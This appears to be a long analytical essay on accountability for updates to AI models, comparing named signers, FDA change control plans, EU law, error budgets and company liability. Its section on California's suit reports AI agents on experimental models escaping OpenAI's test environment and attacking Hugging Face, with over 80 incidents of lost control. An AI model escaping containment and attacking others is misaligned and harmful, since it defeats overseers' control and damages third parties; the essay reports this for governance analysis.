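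The Ministry of Defence then set up the Military Aviation Authority and a chain of *duty holders*. The chain runs from a local commander, such as the head of an air station, through a senior operational commander to the head of the service. Each is personally responsible for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Duty holders accept the risk of operating a type of aircraft on the evidence of its safety case, but they don't sign every repair. Engineers approve individual modifications. When the aircraft or its use changes, the safety case must change too, and the duty holder has to reconsider the risk.

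A duty holder who thinks the risk is too high can stop the flying or refer the matter to the next person in the chain, though stopping it may mean cancelling an operation that other commanders want. This arrangement falls between Marsh's general remit and a signature on each release. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a senior person could answer for a model's overall risk while specialists sign the changes.

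### What counts as a batch

All of these people sign something definite, even if it is only the current edition of a safety case. For an AI model that changes several times a day, there is no obvious equivalent to sign. Cursor's training loop can produce more than thirty versions a week, and one of the changes at Alder in June was to a setting, which nobody would have called a release.

Drug makers have faced a similar problem. In traditional production, a batch is easy to identify because workers mix, process and test a single quantity of material. In continuous manufacturing, ingredients enter at one end while finished product leaves at the other, perhaps for days. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) covers this method. *ICH publishes Guideline Q13 on Continuous Production* explains that a manufacturer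 can define a batch by the amount of material put in, the amount of product that comes out, or the running time at a set flow rate. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported that regulators would also consider other definitions with a scientific justification.

An AI company could borrow any of these definitions. A batch might be all the updates trained on one week's user feedback, the next 10,000 loan decisions, or everything the product does between Monday and Sunday. Each has clear boundaries, so a person could sign for it.

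Signing a drug batch is worthwhile because the maker monitors how it is produced. The company can validate its process by continuously measuring the equipment and material and showing that the process stayed in a *state of control*. Under the guideline RAPS quotes, a process can be in control without being in a steady state, as long as the chosen measurements stay within specified ranges. That standard would suit a model whose weights keep changing. Cursor could set ranges for failed tool calls and for how often the model edits code, then investigate whenever a figure left its range.

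Medicine can wait in quarantine while someone examines the measurements, but a chatbot's answer reaches the user within seconds, and an applicant whom Alder refuses on Monday has already lost the loan by Sunday. If a batch consists of decisions or running time, the signer can approve it only after it has affected people. That may still be useful as an inspection, but it doesn't authorize a release. The signer can approve a batch in advance only if it consists of updates that are held back until someone has examined them. The signer could also approve in advance any version that stays within set limits, but that would mean signing off on the change process instead of each release.

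Sampling is also less reliable for models than for tablets. If production is well controlled, testing a few tablets can reveal a lot about the others made in the same hour. But checking a few hundred of a model's loan decisions may reveal nothing about its decisions on applicants with irregular incomes, if hardly any are in the sample.

The medicines industry hasn't yet settled how far it can trust changing models in its factories. EU regulators' draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing would have kept adaptive models and large language models out of critical uses. After a public consultation in 2025, the European Medicines Agency began to reassess that position and called a workshop for summer 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

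### How many releases one person can sign

Suppose a signer has 1,200 hours a year left for reviews after meetings, training and holidays, and that a proper review takes eight hours. Those eight hours include reading the test results, trying some difficult cases and questioning the people who made the change. The signer could then do 150 proper reviews a year, or about three a week.

| Pattern of updates | Updates a year | Time available for each |
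|---|---|---|
| One retraining a month | 12 | 100 hours |
| Four changes a month, as the people at Alder and its supplier made in June | 48 | 25 hours |
| One update every working day | 250 | 4.8 hours |
| Twenty models that each change as often as Alder's | 960 | 75 minutes |
| Thirty new versions a week | 1,560 | 46 minutes |

If reading the test report and asking one serious question takes two hours, a signer can do this for at most 600 updates a year. Beyond that, the signer will have to approve some updates without even this check. Between 150 and 600 updates a year, some signatures will follow a proper review and others won't, and an outsider can't tell which.

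On these figures, signing every update is practical for a lender with one model like Alder's, but impossible for a large bank with one signer or a company that trains continuously. AI could shorten the reviews, but the signer would then depend on another changing model and would need an independent way to check it.

Bundling is the simplest remedy. Suppose the company releases each week's thirty updates together. If the signer spends eight hours on the bundle as a whole and half an hour on each update, the review takes 23 hours, and 52 such reviews just fit into the year. Testing changes together can also reveal interactions between them, which caused much of the trouble at Alder. But urgent repairs can't wait for the weekly bundle, and when a bundle goes wrong, staff have to search thirty updates for the cause. Bundling would also slow down a training loop like Cursor's.

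The company could instead grade updates by risk. If 5% of the 1,560 updates get the full eight hours, 20% get an hour and a half, and the remaining 75% get automatic tests and a five-minute look, the total is about 1,190 hours, which one person can again manage. The weakness is that risky updates can be graded as low-risk. Alder's staff would probably have put the shorter summaries in the lowest grade, and Anthropic's similar instruction passed weeks of tests. If only 1% of the updates graded low-risk are in the wrong grade, about twelve risky ones a year get five minutes each. Grading updates by what they could affect would be safer than grading them by how small they look, but individually harmless updates can still add up to harm, so the company would also need statistical tests of the change process.

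Finally, the company could appoint more signers. It would need eleven working full time to spend eight hours on each of 1,560 updates. Medicine and engineering both allow people to share the work. Several Qualified Persons can each confirm part of a batch's production, under a written agreement that also settles who assesses deviations. Engineers can each seal their own part of a project while another coordinates the whole. At Alder, a statistician could sign the scoring model and an experienced underwriter the prompt. But someone would still have to examine how the parts worked together, and that person would have the same limit on hours.

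Using several signers, with risk grades and a regular joint test, seems the best of these options. It is also expensive, and the company would have to resist cutting the eight hours to save money.

### What software engineers think

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and academics at a conference in Germany in July 2026. The group agreed that a human must always be accountable for software that AI helps to build. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish." Another insisted that engineers should never blame the AI, because checking its work was their job.

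They were less sure that this could work for a very large AI-managed system. One participant predicted that people would not accept a single person being responsible for it. The alternatives were to make the AI supplier pay for damage or to employ enough staff to really oversee the system. This was one conversation among volunteers, mostly academics, so it can't show how common these opinions are. But the demand for enough staff matches the arithmetic above.

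Van Heesch and colleagues also describe "fly-by approval". When AI agents keep asking for confirmation, people start agreeing without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie banners. So even a signer with enough hours on paper may stop paying attention. However, one participant thought people could be just as responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, provided that it is contained and its behaviour can be measured. A signer could then concentrate on the components that could do the most harm.

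Software engineers have mostly rejected the licensing that would make such signers easy to find. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing because it considered the idea premature and doubted that licences would make software more reliable. One worry was that the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine people on, so a licence would give the public false confidence. NCEES introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 candidates had taken it. Few programmers needed a licence, partly because many American states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products.

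The objection about knowledge is stronger for AI models than it was for ordinary software, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a retrained model will do. It doesn't defeat the case for signatures, since a company needs only a few qualified signers and can leave its other programmers unlicensed. But somebody would have to decide what those signers must know, and knowing last year's models well may not be enough.

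## The view that a person should answer for the change process

On this view, the named person answers for the change process, and staff or software may release any update that follows it. One person can't properly review thirty new versions of a model in a week, but can decide which kinds of update a company allows, how it tests them and what would make it stop releasing them. At Cursor, the named person would have to defend the training reward, the test suites and the pass mark, but wouldn't have to explain the new version produced every five hours.

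After a failure, an investigator would first check whether the update had followed the change process. If it hadn't, the named person would have to explain why nobody stopped the update. If it had, they would have to show that a competent person could have approved the process. This is close to the "reasonable steps" standard for senior managers, except that the company has to write the steps down before anything goes wrong.

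### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has worked this idea out in detail. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This slows improvements to a model that could learn from new patients every month. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain.

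The plan begins with a *description of modifications*. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will implement them, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's devices will adapt separately. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it suggests manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

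The *modification protocol* covers the data, retraining, testing and release of each change. The manufacturer should keep its test data away from the people developing the model and set the pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and hold the version back. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The protocol also describes how the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device. Rollback (returning to an earlier version) appears only in a long list of questions for manufacturers to consider.

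In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. Such an assessment might have caught June's combination of changes at Alder.

An authorised plan is binding, although the FDA's advice on writing plans isn't. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that nobody may sell. The FDA can then seize the device or seek an injunction. The manufacturer usually can't alter the plan without new permission, for example by lowering a pass mark after a version fails. These duties fall on the manufacturer, and the FDA doesn't ask it to name an individual who answers for the plan. A named-person regime would have to add that requirement.

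Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, is one device with such a plan. It examines CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that doctors find hard to tell from about 200 others. On 7 November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared the plan, which lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs besides the scan. Each new version must perform about as well as the one before it and meet the statistical standards the original device met.

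Imvaria has since used the plan to develop a second version that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, most of whom work for Imvaria, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). The new version found 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and the old one found 34. Of the 217 who didn't have it, the new version correctly cleared 191 and the old one 188. These small differences could be due to chance, but the plan required only good evidence that the new version was not worse by ten percentage points or more. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the software uses the old version.

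A ten-point margin is generous for a test that finds only 41% of cases, since it allows the test to miss about eight more of those 83 patients. Imvaria must also show that each version detects the disease in more than 30% of patients who have it and correctly rules it out in more than 80% of those who don't. These minimums matter more with each update because they stay fixed even if the model gets worse.

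Such plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of these were in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that over 1,247 AI devices had been authorised by mid-2025, so probably only a small share of them have a plan.

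### How EU law treats updates

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess whether people are creditworthy. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

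*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining on recent data" and treat the next five years of updates as covered. The FDA would probably reject a plan that vague. But a provider of credit-scoring software assesses its own system under the Act, so no outsider has to agree that the description is precise enough.

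The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. According to July 2025 guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the potential of the most capable models for large-scale harm). The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

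A company that fine-tunes a model often can't know that figure. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company can't estimate the figure either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold. Even a company whose modification reaches it has duties only for that modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

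The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, anything the developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and "never a new model". The developer therefore can't escape its duties by releasing a new version, but retraining doesn't count as a new model however much it changes what users get.

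Computation is a poor measure of which updates need attention. Alder's new prompt used no training computation. The threshold is also ambiguous for a company that trains continuously. A company that uses 1% of the original computation each week will pass the threshold in week 34 if regulators add the weeks together, but never if they count each week separately. The threshold may work for deciding who has to do a provider's paperwork, but the person in charge of updates needs a different test.

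### How small losses and errors add up

Suppose a plan allows each new version to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, because no test is exact and a stricter rule would block some good updates. After 20 updates, the model could be ten percentage points less accurate even though every version passed. In general, if each update may make the model worse by up to *d*, then *k* updates can make it worse by up to *kd*.

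That can happen even if every test result is correct, and test results are sometimes wrong. A common statistical standard lets a worthless update pass 5% of the time. If a team proposes 20 worthless updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests that share data are not independent, so this figure can change, but on average one of the 20 will still pass.

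Reusing test data creates another problem, because developers gradually learn what scores well on it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. Imvaria made the comparison fairer by testing both versions on the same 300 patients, but success on those patients would mean less if the company used them again for versions three, four and five.

A company can compensate by making each test stricter. If each worthless update has only a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to about 5%. But the company then needs about twice as much data per test to keep the same chance (say 80%) of detecting an improvement of a given size. For the 1,560 updates a year that a loop like Cursor's could produce, each test would need nearly four times the original amount. Busy products may have enough data for this, but a small lender won't.

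### Which version to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how an automatic rule should approve updates. In their simulations, a manufacturer keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, some of them bad, and the rule evaluates each one on newly collected patient data. A new version is acceptable if it improves sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model finds) or specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears), and worsens neither by more than five points.

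Feng and colleagues were worried about *bio-creep*, a term from drug testing. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one, drugs can slowly get worse even though each one passes. Feng and colleagues tried one policy that compared each new version of a model with the latest approved version, which resets the baseline after every update, and another that compared it only with the original. They also tried a stricter policy that required each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

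The stricter policy also has an *error budget*. Each test uses an amount equal to the chance that it will approve an unacceptable version. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 for any 15 consecutive rounds, so the company could expect at most one bad approval in about 75 rounds. The amount a test used becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. If the budget runs out, the company has to wait before it can test anything else.

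The table gives the model's average sensitivity at the end of two of the simulations, each of which Feng and colleagues ran 50 times. The results for specificity were almost the same.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
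| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When proposals slowly got worse, each gained slightly on one measure and lost twice as much on the other. Comparing with the latest version let many of them through, and the model lost seven points. When proposals improved at first, comparing with the original worked badly, because the model had become so much better than the original that it could lose much of the gain and still pass. This policy approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, while the stricter one approved about two.

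The FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the latest version would probably have worked well in both simulations. It would still fail for a model that first improves a lot and then declines in small steps, because each new version would pass both comparisons. A plan should therefore also include a comparison with the best version so far.

When most updates are good, the stricter policy lowers average performance by delaying them. In another simulation, every proposed update was four points better than the current version on both measures. Sensitivity averaged 79.0% over time when the manufacturer released every update and 75.3% under the stricter policy. A variant that gives the manufacturer more budget each time it proves a real improvement raised the average only to 75.7%.

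All the policies assume that a version that is better today will still be better next month. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions keep changing, the stricter policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if the original model had been kept. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem by proposing a rule that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and that can withhold the model's predictions when performance drops too often. Alder had the same difficulty in June, when an employer's new shifts changed who was applying.

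Feng and colleagues also found that their policies couldn't limit errors forever without giving up much of the improvement. They suggested that human experts might do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between. A named person could manage that, though a language model that changes every week would need more frequent reviews.

### What the named person would sign

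Suppose Helen Marsh had signed a change plan at Alder in May. It would have needed to cover five things:

- Permitted range: staff may retrain the scoring model monthly and reword the prompt, as long as the summary still includes the applicant's explanation. Changes to the limits for human review need separate approval.
- Baseline: staff compare the whole lending process with May's version, the latest version and the best one so far.
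- Error budget: Alder expects to approve at most one bad update in 75 and pauses updates if it has used up its allowance.
- Monitoring: someone checks approvals, defaults and complaints every week for each main type of applicant.
- Rollback: two named members of staff can each restore the previous version without asking a committee.

The new prompt and the lower limit for human review would both have fallen outside the permitted range. The supplier's switch is harder to deal with, because nobody at Alder made it. Marsh could have required staff to use a fixed version and to test the next one before the supplier withdrew the old one. Only monitoring could have revealed the effect of the employer's new shifts, because they were not an update.

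Monitoring can take years to detect a small fall in approvals. Suppose Alder accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. To detect June's fall from 60% to 45% among applicants with irregular incomes, it needs about 135 of them from before the change and 135 from after. To detect a fall from 60% to 57%, it needs about 3,300 from each period. If 100 such people apply each month, Alder would detect the large fall in about six weeks and the small one in nearly three years. So there is no point in Marsh signing a three-point limit that depends on live approvals alone.

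Running the same past applications through the old and new versions is faster, and it separates the effect of an update from the effect of a change in who applies. But it can't show what the underwriters would have decided after reading a shorter summary, unless Alder pays some of them to read both summaries.

Rollback can also be complicated. The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, in which case Marsh needs another fallback, such as having underwriters read the bank statements themselves. The old version may contain a security flaw that the new one fixed. Restoring it also doesn't help people Alder has already refused, so the plan should require staff to review those cases.

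The biggest weakness of Marsh's plan is that she could make it too easy to meet. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it, but no regulator would have to approve Alder's. Marsh could choose a wide margin and a convenient baseline, follow her plan and still harm applicants, so someone who doesn't report to her should review it. A large bank could use its independent model testers, but a smaller lender might have to pay an outsider.

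### Is a language model's behaviour too broad for a plan?

Fibresolve answers one question about one disease, so two percentages describe much of what matters. A language model can write about almost anything and can fail in ways nobody has thought to list. The FDA wants the changes in a plan to be specific and to stay within the device's intended use, and it thinks some changes don't belong in any plan. A general chatbot is meant for almost any use, so it's unclear what a plan for one could usefully rule out.

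A plan can restrict the changes without listing every possible output. "Staff may reword the prompt but must keep these six instructions" is a clear rule, even if nobody can predict each answer. A company may also use only a few of a model's abilities. Alder, for example, needs its model to summarise bank statements and can ignore how well it does other tasks. The objection is therefore much weaker against a lender that uses a language model for one task than against a developer that sells one for every task.

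Even for a narrow task, though, tests catch only what someone thought to measure, as Anthropic and Cursor both found, so a plan has to allow for surprises. The company could release each update to a few users first and stop if complaints rise, even if the update has passed every test. It should release one change at a time and record who has which version, so that it can tell which change the complaints are about.

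A developer of general models could still use a plan for routine updates, such as small fixes and retraining on the same kind of data. New tools or abilities would fall outside the plan and need their own review, perhaps with a signature on the release. The named person would answer for where the company drew that line and how quickly it responded to problems. They would not have to promise that the model will always behave well, since nobody could honestly do that.

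Rare but serious failures are the hardest to cover. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, a company needs about three million representative test conversations with no failures. It would have to repeat this for every new version, which is hardly practical for an update loop like Cursor's. For such failures, the plan should rely on limits that hold however the model behaves, such as not giving it the power to delete files or move money.

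## The view that the company should answer, and no single person

The fourth view is that Alder itself should answer for its model, whereas the earlier views all put that responsibility on a person. If June's changes led the model to wrongly refuse people loans, Alder should compensate them and pay any penalty, whoever wrote the new prompt. Alder would then decide for itself what to do about the product manager.

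Alder has the test reports, the code history and the contract with the supplier, so it can find out what went wrong more easily than any outsider. It also keeps the savings from shorter summaries and fewer human reviews, so it seems fair that it should pay when these go wrong. It can pay far more than Helen Marsh could, and it can discipline the product manager and the head of operations, who hold no named role.

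Company liability also suits models that change often. A refused applicant would have to show that Alder's lending process wronged them, but wouldn't need to show which of June's changes was to blame or who made it. By the time of the claim, Marsh might be working for another lender, but Alder could still pay.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares two ways of holding a company liable. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a duty-based rule it pays only if it failed to take the precautions the law required. Strict liability affects how often a company updates its model as well as how carefully. Suppose each update earns £1,000 but causes £1,500 of harm on average, even after proper testing. A company that tests properly will keep releasing updates under the duty-based rule but will stop under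 strict liability.

### The moral crumple zone

The fairness argument for this view draws on *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Elish (2019), which compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

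In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. They had misread the situation, partly because the control room had no direct gauge of how much cooling water there was. The plant's managers had also let a problem with clogged filters continue for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One of them responded wrongly by raising the nose, and the plane stalled. Later, the stall warning sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

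Elish also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down, so she bore some blame. But within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

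At Alder, the underwriters are most likely to end up in this position, because they decided June's borderline cases without seeing the applicants' explanations. Someone who had to sign a new version every 46 minutes would face a similar risk.

The argument is weaker against naming Marsh. Elish wrote about the people nearest to an accident, and more about public blame than legal liability. Marsh can pay for better monitoring or delay a release, and naming her might protect the underwriters by directing attention to someone with more control. Making only the company liable doesn't guarantee them that protection, because a company that has just paid damages has good reason to blame its staff.

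Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to examine the accidents before the public heard about them. A regulator could likewise investigate before it names anyone.

### When a sanction deters

Suppose someone gains *g* by skipping a test and has a probability *p* of suffering a sanction *S*. If they care only about money, the sanction deters them only if *pS* is greater than *g*. If skipping tests saves Alder £200,000 and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, the fine must exceed £2 million, because a 10% chance of a £2 million fine has an expected cost of £200,000.

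But Marsh decides how much testing to do, and her incentives may differ from Alder's. Suppose she gets a £20,000 bonus for releasing updates quickly and would lose it if she tested them properly. The worst Alder can do is dismiss her, which would cost her £120,000. The table uses these illustrative figures and the same 10% chance that someone finds out.

| Situation | Marsh's gain from skipping tests | Her loss if someone finds out | Her expected loss | What she does |
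|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alder can punish her | £20,000 | £120,000 | £12,000 | Skips tests |
| A regulator can also fine her £100,000 | £20,000 | £220,000 | £22,000 | Tests |
| Alder raises her fixed salary to cover the risk of a fine | £20,000 | £220,000 | £22,000 | Tests |
| Alder promises to repay the fine | £20,000 | £120,000 | £12,000 | Skips tests |
| Alder raises the bonus for speed to £30,000 | £30,000 | £220,000 | £22,000 | Skips tests |

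Higher pay doesn't always undo a personal sanction. Marsh receives the higher salary whether or not she tests, so the fine still gives her a reason to test. That reason disappears if Alder repays the fine, which lawyers call an *indemnity*, or offers her a bigger bonus for speed. If Alder could see which tests Marsh had skipped, it could withhold the bonus itself, and the regulator's fine would add nothing. Personal sanctions are useful when a company can't observe its staff well enough or punish them enough.

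Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, worked through a similar case. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and an employee can cut the chance of one from 4% to 1% by spending $2,000 on care. The company is strictly liable, but its harshest penalty for the employee is to withhold about $32,000 in wages. Carelessness costs the employee only about $970 on average, so the employee won't spend the $2,000.

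If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000, which is enough to make them take care. The company must pay the employee about $1,000 more to make up for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. On Polinsky and Shavell's account, companies should therefore sometimes welcome personal fines on their staff. Polinsky and Shavell would also reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, so that the two payments together equal the harm.

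### Insurance and companies that cannot pay

According to a reference article on FindLaw, it would matter little whether a company or its employees were liable if they could all pay in full and bargain easily with one another. In practice, employees can rarely pay for serious harm, and sometimes the company can't either.

Suppose a start-up has £3 million and saves £500,000 by skipping tests, again with a 10% chance that someone finds out. Only a fine above £5 million would deter it, but it can't lose more than £3 million. Its expected loss is at most £300,000, so it skips the tests. Banning its founder from the industry might work better. Compulsory insurance would at least compensate victims, and an insurer could charge more to companies that release untested updates if it could identify them.

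If an insurer pays Marsh's fine, she has no more reason to test than if Alder pays it. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow insurance and indemnities, as long as the company and the employee together pay for all the harm. The company and the employee would then weigh the benefit of reducing the employee's risk against the harm from more accidents. The FCA, however, doesn't let firms pay its fines for their staff or insure against those fines.

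### How liability can discourage monitoring

Fining a company for every violation the authorities detect can discourage it from monitoring its staff, as Arlen and Kraakman show with an example. If the company doesn't monitor, five employees break the rules and the authorities detect one case in five, so it expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor, only three break the rules, but the authorities detect half of the cases, partly because they can obtain the company's records. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it won't monitor, and a larger fine gives it even more reason not to. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from looking for misconduct.

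Alder could face the same problem. A weekly check of approvals by type of applicant would catch some bad updates, but it would also record every one that Alder caught too late. Arlen and Kraakman propose heavy penalties, with a large reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of £400,000 that the authorities detect half the time, it would pay £800,000.

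Arlen and Kraakman mainly studied deliberate misconduct, though they think the same basic structure works for accidents if the company is strictly liable for them. Their solution also requires courts to decide how much monitoring is enough, and UK lawyers keep asking the FCA a similar question about senior managers.

### Proposals for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that any US state could adopt. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, promoted it in July 2026. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

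If several such developers contributed to a model, for example because one fine-tuned another's, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. That developer could then claim shares from the others. Ordinary business users such as Alder would be exempt, and a developer couldn't use a contract to make them cover its liability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is locked inside a developer's labs. This problem is worse when the model has changed many times since the harm. Under the bill, a developer also couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted unexpectedly. But the thresholds exclude most of the harm that updates cause, including everything that happened at Alder. The bill's definition of a developer could also include a chief executive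 with day-to-day control over training or releases, so the bill isn't purely about companies.

A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any AI developer. Friedman (2025) proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other leading AI companies should pay what the responsible one can't. If a disaster cost $200 billion and the responsible developer could pay $50 billion, its competitors would share the remaining $150 billion, with the riskier ones paying more. The companies would therefore have a reason to watch one another, and they could set up a joint insurance fund that required certain safety practices.

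A developer might take more risks if its competitors will share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the competitors should pay only once the developer has run out of money. Friedman would estimate how risky each company is from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. But none of these would fall if a company tested its updates more carefully, so the estimate would also need a measure such as how often the company's updates fail.

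*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate crime, modelled on the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. This defence is similar to "reasonable steps", but the burden of proof is on the company. Parliament decided in 2016 not to place that burden on individual bank managers.

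According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, a criminal conviction adds little to the penalties that civil law could impose on a company, because a company can't go to prison. Slabe values the public condemnation that a conviction brings, and also wants courts to be able to withdraw a model or supervise a company's reforms. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) likewise argues that civil liability can't express a community's condemnation the way criminal law does.

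### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slabe notes that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. When a victim has commercial reasons not to sue, only a public authority may be left to hold the company to account.

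On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) names two OpenAI entities and no individual, though it leaves room for up to 100 further defendants. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

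Suing the company makes sense here because the alleged failures probably weren't all one person's doing. They involve the choice of models, the design of the test environment and weeks of missed warnings. The models were also still experimental, so a rule that someone must sign each release might never have applied.

In its suit against OpenAI, California wants court orders that would change the company's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would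 total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI allegedly misled, but the court orders and the surrender of profits may matter more.

The 80 incidents also illustrate Arlen and Kraakman's worry, because a company with worse records might have had fewer incidents to admit. If California wins, a court could avoid rewarding poor records by treating OpenAI's record-keeping and disclosures to investigators as reasons to reduce the penalty, while still penalising any attempt to mislead the public.

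### Software updates in EU product liability law

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it first sold the product. It can no longer do this if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a company sold a device like Fibresolve in the EU and a retrained version injured a patient by missing a disease, the company couldn't avoid liability by citing the first version's good results.

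A substantially modified product counts as a new product, even if the modification results from an AI system's continued learning, and a new ten-year period for claims normally begins. Another company that makes such a modification outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

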